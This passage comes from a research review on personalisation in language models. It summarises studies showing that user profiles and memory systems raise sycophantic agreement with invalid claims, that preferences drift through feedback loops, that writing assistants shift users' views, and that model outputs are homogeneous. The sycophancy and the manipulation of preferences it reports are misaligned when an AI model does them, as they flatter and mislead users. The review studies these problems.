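But models mirrored users more when they could work out the users' politics. Each model guessed every participant's views, and participants judged how accurate the guesses were. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants, and Claude's for 45%. Explanations were about a quarter to half a point closer to a participant's views when the model's guess was very accurate than when it made no guess.

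Participants had not asked for tailored explanations, so this is a plausible case of hidden conformity. But the effect is small, and people whose politics are easy to guess may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings.

### Why a grader must know whether the user is right

Jain and colleagues could treat agreement with the user as a fault because the Reddit community had already judged each dispute. Usually nobody has settled who is right, and in those cases how often a model agrees is a poor measure of sycophancy.

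Suppose users make ten true claims and ten false ones. One model agrees with nine of the true claims and one of the false ones, while another agrees with five of each. Both agree half the time, but the first endorses 10% of the false claims and the second 50%. A personalised model might also agree more often for a good reason, such as having information about the user that supports the claim.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader, a language model with detailed instructions, that first labels the user's claim with terms such as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags inappropriate agreement only if the reply fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Disputing a valid claim counts as a different error.

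Claims based on faith or values have their own label because they should not be judged by evidence. The model should engage with such claims respectfully, without endorsing or disputing them. It should normally give an unverifiable claim, such as "my boss yelled at me today", the benefit of the doubt unless the claim shows signs of distorted thinking.

The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. In all 24 disagreements, it objected to a reply that the majority had accepted. Its absolute objection rates are therefore probably too high, and differences between conditions are more trustworthy.

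### Where training can reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this grader to examine three possible sources of inappropriate agreement: human preferences, the criteria that automated judges use in training, and information about the user in the input.

The data on human preferences come from three datasets in which people compared responses. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers choosing the more helpful response, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

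| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Much of this preference is no cause for concern, because people should prefer agreement when a claim is valid. But visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships, while the annotators of Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement. So it matters who gives the feedback and what the developers ask them to judge.

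Rewarding a model for justified agreement could still teach it to agree with invalid claims. If most claims in a dataset are valid, the model may learn that agreement is rewarded without learning that the reward depends on the claim being valid.

Developers also train models with automated judges, which score responses against a written set of criteria called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for appealing values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

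The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that either emphasised one of 20 such values or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the emphasised values, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral rubric. The gap between the first two rates grew throughout training, and by the end the rate was higher with the emphasised value than with its opposite for all 20 values.

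This shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree with users, but not that most rubrics do, because the researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause the problem from a list of 3,602. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising a value sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. Training directly on users' ratings, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o rollback, may create a stronger incentive to agree.

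### What a matching profile does

To test the effect of personal information in the input, Bhattacharjee and colleagues created SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages to which a sycophantic model would respond badly. Each message fits one of 953 invented people and contains a claim of known validity. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the messages to make disagreement feel difficult, for example by having an expert in one field make a false claim about another.

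Fourteen models replied to the messages after receiving different kinds of context. The table shows the average change in inappropriate agreement, compared with no context.

| Context before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
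| Long conversation with the user | +1.70 |
| Long conversation with a very different person | +2.2 |
| Profile of the user, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 |

The one-paragraph profile of the user raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose for every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

The comparison with the mismatched profile is the most useful part of the experiment. The models became more agreeable when the profile belonged to the person making the claim. A mismatched profile did not have the same effect, so the presence of a description or extra text does not explain the change. The profile did not make the claim any truer, so the models had no good reason to become more agreeable. The grader did not record whether replies mentioned the profile, so the experiment did not test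 disclosure.

However, talking to a different person beforehand also raised agreement, by slightly more than talking to the user did. Personal conversation may make a model more accommodating whoever it is about, much as the unrelated conversations did for some models in the experiment with students.

A profile also had less influence when a long technical conversation separated it from the message. Developers cannot rely on this effect, because a memory system may insert the profile again with each request. On average, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by almost the same amount for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94).

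### How a memory can lose the correction

A profile can also mislead a model by leaving something out. Suppose the analyst tells her assistant that a supplier's discount is permanent, and the assistant points out that the contract limits it to a year. If the memory system stores only "user expects the discount to be permanent", the assistant may repeat her mistake in a later budget.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built a benchmark called MIST (Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests) to study this problem. It has 598 questions on science, medicine and morality. The moral questions come from a dataset that excluded controversial norms. The test works as follows:

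1. A model invents a plausible misconception that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer.
2. Two models simulate a conversation in which a user expresses the misconception and an assistant replies.
3. The model under test answers the question with no history, with the whole conversation, or with memories that a commercial memory system has extracted from it.

The researchers count only questions that the model answers correctly with no history, and measure how often it then switches to the answer suggested by the misconception:

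$$\text{sycophancy rate} = P(y_i = y_i^* \mid y_i^0 = \hat{y}_i)$$

$y_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $y_i^*$ is the wrong answer that the misconception supports, $y_i^0$ is the model's answer with no history, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the correct answer. The table shows results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model receives | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
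| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The whole conversation also contains the misconception, so access to the user's views cannot by itself explain the difference. Bensal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to extraction, because the memory systems tend to keep short statements of the user's views and drop the context that corrects them.

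Results from varied conversations support this explanation. When the simulated assistant criticised a moral misconception instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate barely changed (43.7% to 42.1%). The rate for Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant says, fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism, since the correction then appeared in the user's own words.

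The way software presents the material to the model also affects the rate. On the moral questions, the same conversation text produced a rate of 12.6% with a minimal prompt and 21.4% with a prompt that presented it as memories. The "memory" label may lead a model to treat the text as something it should act on.

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and checked the effect of each on a separate test of factual recall.

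| Version | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, morality | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mem0 | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Prompt warns that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extraction includes the assistant's messages | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of the conversation replace extracted memories | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries did best, but they still led to about twice as much sycophancy on moral questions as the whole conversation did. The researchers also had no method for updating old summaries, so contradictions would build up over a long history.

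Bensal and colleagues included the assistant's messages by relabelling them as the user's. The resulting memories often attributed both the misconception and its correction to the user. The researchers think it would be better to record both positions and who held each. For the analyst, that would mean storing her belief about the discount next to the contract's one-year limit.

Memories can also help a model correct its mistakes, so removing memory altogether would lose this benefit. When the simulated user was right about a moral question that the model had first got wrong, the model gave the right answer about 87% of the time with memories from Mem0 and 72% of the time with the whole conversation. There were few such questions, so both figures are imprecise.

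Some of the switches on moral questions may reflect uncertainty about the task more than a tendency to please the user. A model given a memory of someone's moral principle may treat it as the standard that person wants to use to judge the case. This explanation works less well for science and medicine, where the effect was much smaller but still present.

### When agreement is reasonable

Many questions have no correct answer for a user profile to distort. Tolety and colleagues ask whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is sycophantic in such cases, and whether a model must always stay neutral. Neutrality would be little help to someone choosing between two jobs. A person who cares most about time with family should get different advice from one who cares most about pay.

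Jain and colleagues also concede that some mirroring may help in personal advice, even though it would be inappropriate in political discussions, and that removing it entirely could deprive users of empathy they value. But a good adviser can start from someone's values and still raise an objection.

The job seeker's values are a good reason for the recommendation to change, but the facts about working hours should stay the same. An opening such as "since family time matters most to you" also shows her the basis of the advice, so she can reject it if her priorities have changed. This disclosure is more useful than a general notice that answers may be personalised.

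There is some evidence that personalisation can make models warmer without making them less independent. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compares personalised and ordinary answers from nine models. In disputes from the same Reddit forum, personalisation made seven of the models significantly more emotionally validating, but it did not systematically change how they assigned blame. When users made open-ended requests for advice, personalisation made models less likely to accept the user's description of the problem.

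These results are hard to reconcile with the large increases in agreement that Jain and colleagues found for Gemini and Claude. The studies used different models, profiles and measures, so the effect may depend heavily on how a developer implements personalisation. The lack of a significant change in GPT 5.1 also supports this explanation.

### Invented profiles and real users

The tests with the best experimental control are also the least realistic. SycoDrift's invented people have clear, consistent preferences, and every message was written to exploit those preferences. A real profile might contain a taste in music, an upcoming job interview and a half-finished essay, none of it relevant to the next request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that their figures probably overstate the effect of personalisation in ordinary use.

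The experiment also ran with the models' reasoning modes, which work through a problem before answering, switched off. Reasoning might help a model detect a false claim, or it might help the model justify agreeing. Each model wrote only one reply, so the experiment could not test what happens when a user responds to agreement by making a stronger claim.

MIST's conversations are synthetic too. Human annotators rated 90% of the sampled conversations about science and medicine, and 76% of those about morality, as at least partly realistic overall. However, every user in the main test had a misconception directly relevant to the later question, which would be unusual in practice.

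In studies with real people, many things besides personalisation can change during the study. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days. Some used an ordinary model, while others used one personalised from earlier conversations or from a survey. Several changes in how people interacted with the AI came mainly from repeated use, not from personalisation. Without the group using the ordinary model, the researchers could easily have attributed these changes to personalisation.

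## How does repeated adaptation drift over time?

Repeated adaptation can make a user's profile less accurate, change what the user wants and move the model's behaviour further from its default. Some evidence supports all three, but most of it comes from simulations or single sessions. Few studies have followed real users for more than a few weeks.

### Three changes that can look the same

Suppose in January the analyst opened some briefing notes with the conclusion and others with the background. By December, every draft the model writes for her opens with the conclusion, and she rarely edits one. Three changes could explain this.

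| What has drifted | What is true in December | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The profile | She still wants both openings, but the profile contains only one | Compare the profile with notes she writes without the assistant |
| Her preferences | She now likes the opening she kept being offered | Compare her with similar people who did not use the assistant |
| The model's behaviour | The model uses this opening even when another would suit the request better | Send the same request without her profile, or to the original model |

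These changes can also reinforce one another. An inaccurate profile changes the drafts, and the drafts may then change the user's taste until it matches the profile.

### How acceptance becomes confirmation

Nobody has to intend any of this, because an ordinary feedback loop can produce it:

1. The assistant guesses which opening the analyst wants and drafts the note that way.
2. She is tired and the draft is good enough, so she accepts it even if she would have preferred the other opening.
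3. The system counts her acceptance as evidence that the guess was right.
4. The other opening appears in fewer drafts, so she has fewer chances to choose it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she truly wants the conclusion first in 60% of her notes and the background first in 40%. She makes sure that one note in four has the opening she wants, and accepts the other three as they arrive. Each month, the system calculates the share $p$ of last month's finished notes that opened with the conclusion. It then leans towards the more common opening, using it in a share $q$ of the new drafts:

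$$q = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The share of finished notes that open with the conclusion becomes

$$p' = 0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75\,q$$

The first term covers the notes she checks, and the second covers those she accepts as they are.

| Month | Drafts that open with the conclusion | Finished notes that do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 83% |
| 4 | 96% | 87% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% |

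She still wants this opening 40% of the time, but it now appears in only 2% of drafts. As with the journal's abstracts, the loss comes from favouring the more common choice, but here it also requires a user too tired to check every note. If she checked them all, the record would stay at 60%.

The system's own statistics would look reassuring, because she changes the opening of about 12% of drafts in the first month and 10% in the fifth. The assistant has improved in a narrow sense, since always using the more common opening leads to the fewest mistakes if it cannot tell which notes need which. But it has lost nearly every chance to learn when she wants the background first, such as when the reader is new to the subject.

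Researchers worried about similar loops before chatbots became common. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models how repeated exposure can push a user's interest in something to an extreme, but notes that experiments on such effects had produced conflicting results. Repetition can also bore users, which works against the loop, as *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) notes when contrasting its model with other work. The analyst might tire of identical openings too, but this would help only if she acted on it.

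### How guesses build up in a profile

A profile can also become inaccurate because the model adds details that the user never gave. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model classified 35% to 49% of each model's claims about the person as based on a stereotype or on no evidence.

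That range depends heavily on the tasks. The rate reached 59% for imaginative tasks, such as describing a stranger's apartment from a job and two hobbies, which require making things up, compared with 27% for more concrete ones. A memory system might store far fewer invented details.

A small pilot by Sun and colleagues is more relevant to drift. The models updated a profile after each of eight rounds of conversation. Nine of the 12 models added inferred details at a roughly steady rate, typically 5 to 15 per round. The five that added them fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of their earlier inferences. However, the pilot used just two invented people, and its prompt told the models to preserve existing details. It shows that inferences can accumulate when a model isn't prompted to remove them, but commercial systems may behave differently.

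Records of behaviour can make a system's guess about a user's preferences look better supported than it is. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined real users' engagement with content and found that in 77% of preference histories the user kept returning to the same category, a pattern it treats as a basis for stable personalisation. But people can return only to what a platform shows them, so some of the consistency may come from what the platform showed them earlier.

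### How far a profile moves a model from its default

A profile can change a model's answers considerably, even without a long history. PRISK, Wang and colleagues' test framework, compares 13 models' default answers with their answers after receiving a profile, past conversations or both. It covers irrelevant personal details, preference narrowing (the loss of useful options) and sycophancy, which here includes giving up a neutral position to match the user's preferences.

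To measure narrowing, the researchers combined 50 user profiles with 100 open-ended requests for advice. They pooled the models' answers into a list of about 20 options per request and identified the set $A$ that would be useful to each user. If $C$ is the set of options that a model recommends, its score is

$$\text{useful-item recall} = \frac{|C \cap A|}{|A|}$$

A model that recommends four of a user's ten useful options scores 40%. The other two scores come mainly from a judge model. All three run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table averages the published scores over the 13 models.

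| Score | No context | Past conversations | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant details | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Including useful options | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

The main result is an average "degradation" of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% on the three measures. These are percentage-point drops between the first and last columns. In relative terms, the models lost about half of the useful options they had included by default and about 71% of their resistance to sycophancy.

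The profile harmed the responses more than the past conversations did on every measure. The models also omitted different options depending on attributes such as gender, age and health, so the omissions were not just random. Reversing a preference in the profile switched 94.8% of the responses in a test of neutrality to the opposite side.

When prompted to consider first whether they needed the personal information, models left out many of the irrelevant details. However, the five models tested recovered only about 6 to 14 points of useful-item recall. The narrowing had removed options that would have helped that particular user, not just unsuitable ones. A narrower answer is not always worse, though, since a user may prefer three well-explained suggestions to eight brief ones.

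PRISK and *DRIFTLENS* (2026) both test single answers, so they measure an immediate shift rather than a gradual one. *DRIFTLENS* found that stored personal details changed the reasoning that models wrote out for open-ended questions by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations. Neither study shows whether the shift would grow over a year of use.

Deleting a profile reverses such a shift, but it would not undo a change to the model's weights. In *PRISM-X* (2026), real people judging models blind consistently preferred those fine-tuned on human preferences, but the same training amplified sycophancy and relationship-seeking. The researchers note that people made these judgements over a short period, while the effects of such traits may take months or years to appear.

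### Do suggestions change the writer?

People's own views can also move towards what a system offers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Some got suggestions in favour of social media, and others got suggestions against it.

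Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that people with an AI writing assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's position, and more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterwards. A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift.

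These assistants were deliberately biased. When a writer argued strongly against the intended bias, GPT-3 tended to follow the writer, so Jakesch and colleagues inserted hidden instructions throughout the text to prevent this. A personalised assistant would follow the writer more often. It might strengthen the views a writer already holds instead of replacing them, but these experiments did not test that.

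Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions with a similar assistant, to find out how the influence works. Suggestions often arrived before people had finished forming their own ideas. The writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought. Many reworded what they accepted but kept its framing. "It's the same ideas, but just written differently," one said. Even people who disagreed with a suggestion sometimes wrote a reply to it, so the suggestion still determined their topic.

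Two participants said they came to trust the assistant as they wrote. They read the first few suggestions in full, then began accepting later ones without reading to the end. This is the second step of the loop, and here it took only minutes. The participants still felt in control because they could always reject or edit the text.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that their essay covered it were about four times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. This association probably arose partly because the assistant continued whatever the person had just typed, so someone already writing about bullying would see more suggestions about it.

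The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than those who wrote alone, while people with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections. The assistants therefore influenced what people wrote about as well as which side they took. But each person wrote only one post, so the results do not show how long the influence lasts, or whether the analyst would come to prefer an opening just because she kept accepting it.

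### When satisfaction stops being evidence

If a system can change what people want, their satisfaction no longer shows that it served them well. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores the system's actions. In the paper's framework, the scores depend on the person's state of mind $\theta_t$ at time $t$, which the system can influence.

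A natural aim is to please the person at every moment. If $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action and $H$ is the number of steps, the system then maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also makes him a believer, so each later exposure scores +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, and he will be pleased with the result.

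One remedy is to judge everything by Bob's original preferences, replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$. This protects him if he starts as a sceptic. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will push him back towards belief if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Original preferences can also be a poor guide to what will make someone happy. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that kept helping him pursue that ambition would make him miserable.

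The researchers compare eight possible aims and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the most cautious allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having no system, which in Bob's case means the system does nothing.

The mathematics does not determine which influence is acceptable. The same numbers would describe good teaching if the −100 were a child's dislike of the first piano lesson and the +100 a later love of music. The analyst's high ratings in December could mean that the assistant had learned her taste or that it had formed it. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing, which her ratings alone do not show.

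### The lock-in hypothesis

The loop could also entrench beliefs across a population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn from people who have become more confident in them as a result.

In one mathematical model, an AI system and $N-1$ users all try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations. The AI combines the users' beliefs with its own and reports the result. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become overconfident, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

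Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives each user's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Otherwise, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users, any weights above 0.1 on both sides are enough for lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would only shrink the echo chamber from everyone to a single user. Their formula suggests that a lone user is harder to lock in at equal levels of trust, because $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ itself must then exceed 1, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. But a personalised system is designed to give its user's views a great deal of weight, which raises $\lambda_1$.

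The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that knew only what they believed. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. This is not very surprising, since nobody in the simulation could obtain new evidence.

An analysis of WildChat, a collection of real users' ChatGPT conversations, measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over about a year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the chat site switched to a newer version of a model.

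That timing fits the hypothesis, but other things may have changed on the same dates. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six analyses pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not ($p = 0.07$). They describe the evidence as preliminary. It also comes from models shared by all users, so it cannot show what personalisation would do.

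### Studies that follow real users are few

The largest month-long trial concerns whom people want to talk to rather than how they write. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, randomly assigning them to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

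| Would choose AI to discuss personal issues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% |
| Personal conversations | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended conversations | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal conversations | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The share of all participants who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Daily use alone does not explain the change, because people who had non-personal conversations hardly changed their minds. But the other participants may have changed theirs because they learned that ChatGPT was more helpful than they expected. The trial measured what people said they would choose, not whom they later talked to, and did not compare personalised with ordinary responses.

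*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a 14-day study of a companion agent, found that participants' opening messages became about 3.4% shorter each day. At that rate, they would be about a third shorter by the end of the study. Average helpfulness ratings rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Participants may have learned that the agent could help them with less information. But shorter messages also give a system less information for correcting its assumptions about the user.

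*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) followed people over three working sessions and found that an agent with memory improved collaboration. Some participants felt its responses were less personal when tasks came from different domains, which suggests that preferences learned in one kind of work do not transfer easily to another. None of these studies tracked a user's profile, unaided writing and drafts together for months, which would be the most direct way to distinguish the three kinds of drift.

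### People also change for good reasons

A profile that never changes will become inaccurate too. The analyst may get a new director who knows nothing about the contracts, or decide after a serious mistake that she wants the caveats back.

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, measured how often people's preferences change after planned experiences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people repeatedly rated their everyday preferences. They also named experiences they had planned and, for each one, rated six preferences it might affect. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Ratings also fluctuate for other reasons, so the experiences may not have caused every change.

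The researchers used these results to generate six-month conversation histories for 360 simulated users. In one history, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. When she mentions the new job, she does not state the new preference. The models then had to choose which of five responses would suit her now.

All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time across the whole test, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly by design, because the test includes only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. Some changes would also be hard for a person to infer, such as a new chief executive losing interest in Socratic discussion.

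Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so finding the right conversation was not the main difficulty. A single sentence stating the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Memory systems can make the problem worse. In a case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a user's dietary preferences changed over a series of tasks. A system that retrieved the notes most similar to each request could not give outdated notes less weight, and it performed worse than a system that maintained an updated summary.

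## How alike are language model outputs, and the texts people write with them?

On many open-ended requests, different language models give much the same answer, and people who let a model write a large part of a text tend to produce more similar texts. The size of both effects is less certain, because many studies lack a good baseline. Personalisation changes a shared model's default output, so measuring its effect on variety requires first knowing how varied that output is.

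### Two measures of variety

Suppose a model writes 100 metaphors about time. It compares time to a river in 80 of them, to a thief in 10 and to a weaver in 10.

One way to measure the variety of a set of answers is average similarity, the average cosine between the embeddings (content vectors) of each pair. Higher values mean less variety, and the measure equals 1 minus the variety score in OP-Bench. It takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as an idea. But embeddings also reflect topic, length and tone, so two answers can score as similar while expressing different ideas.

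The other measure is the effective number of ideas. A person or a model labels each answer with its main idea, and $p_k$ is the share of answers with idea $k$. Then

$$\text{effective number} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is $0.8 \times 0.223 + 2 \times 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.64$, and $e^{0.64}$ is about 1.9, so the 100 metaphors have about as much variety as if they were split evenly between two ideas.

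A value near 2 could mean an even split between two ideas or one dominant idea with a few rare ones, so also reporting the share of the most common idea helps. The result also depends on how finely the labeller divides ideas, for example on whether a river and a stream count as one idea.

Without a human baseline, neither measure shows that a model has reduced variety. If people also compared time to a river in 80% of their metaphors, the model would only be matching them.

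### The "Artificial Hivemind"

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 WildChat requests that have many possible good answers. More than half asked for creative content, such as a short poem about watching a sunset. The researchers then had more than 70 models answer 100 of the requests 50 times each, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness.

Each model gave very similar answers to the same request. For 79% of requests, the average similarity of a model's 50 answers was above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Rewording a request made little difference. The average similarity was 0.82 for answers to the same wording and 0.78 for answers to different wordings of the same request.

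Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

The paper's best-known example is a set of metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models. The researchers plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They warned that repeated exposure to such uniform text could make human thought more uniform too. They also tried a method of choosing tokens meant to increase variety, but most answers remained similar. They concluded that developers needed to address the problem in training.

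### What survives a stricter comparison

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), using some of the original answers and new ones from 15 newer models. They rejected the description of the answers as forming two clusters. In their data, a two-dimensional plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, so it could hide most of the structure. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings each found more than two clusters.

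They also had a language model label what each of 750 new answers compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. These shares overlap because some answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85% and the effective number of ideas was 1.86. In the original answers that the researchers could obtain, which came from 43 models, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%.

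Even with this correction, the models don't look varied, because one idea appears in 80% to 90% of their answers, which is arguably more uniform than two clusters would be. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so the example probably overstates how uniform metaphors usually are.

More importantly, they criticise the baseline. Answers to the same request share a topic, and usually a length and format, so they will be more similar than answers to unrelated requests, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on how the researchers identified ideas. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers express the same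 idea.

Some of the original effect remains. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity, even with the method meant to increase variety. This was two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The more recent models also had an average within-model similarity of 0.805.

Neither study had a human baseline. This matters especially for the river, because people have used it as a metaphor for time since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests through a crowdsourcing site, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

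They also showed that changing the prompt, for instance by asking for a metaphor that avoids clichés, increased variety as measured by embeddings. This weakens the case that only a change in training can help. But with the most successful prompts, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, and this increase was not statistically significant. Some of the apparent gain in variety may have come from more varied wording.

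The data show that different models often have the same most common answer to an open request, and that their answers are more similar than the request alone explains. The data don't show that the answers reduce to two ideas or that they are less varied than people's.

### A census of one-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided the problems with embeddings by counting identical words. The study asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as naming a tree, a tool or a fruit. It put most prompts to each model eight times.

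Oak made up 95% of the trees named and hammer 95% of the tools. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The most common answer made up at least 80% of answers in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. The one-word limit did not cause this concentration. When Parikh removed it, oak was still the first tree named in 95% of replies.

Parikh could compare the models with people on 20 of the categories, because an older study had recorded the first example each participant gave.

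| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer | 69% | 36% |
| Share of trees that were oaks | 95% | 31% |
| Share of fruits that were oranges | 0.4% | 14% |
| Effective number of answers (14 categories, one answer per model or person) | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The models' answers were more uniform than the participants' in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where 66% of participants named their own, the United States, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France and Canada.

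This is better evidence than the metaphors are that models are less varied than people, but the comparison isn't exact. The participants were listing as many examples as they could, while the models gave one. The participants were also American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader population would probably have varied more. One-word answers are also weak evidence of how varied longer texts are.

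Switching to another assistant may not add much variety either, because models that avoid the favourite often share a second choice. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. To compare individual models, Parikh calculated how surprising each model's answers were given everyone else's:

$$\text{surprisal} = \text{average of } -\log_2 q(a)$$

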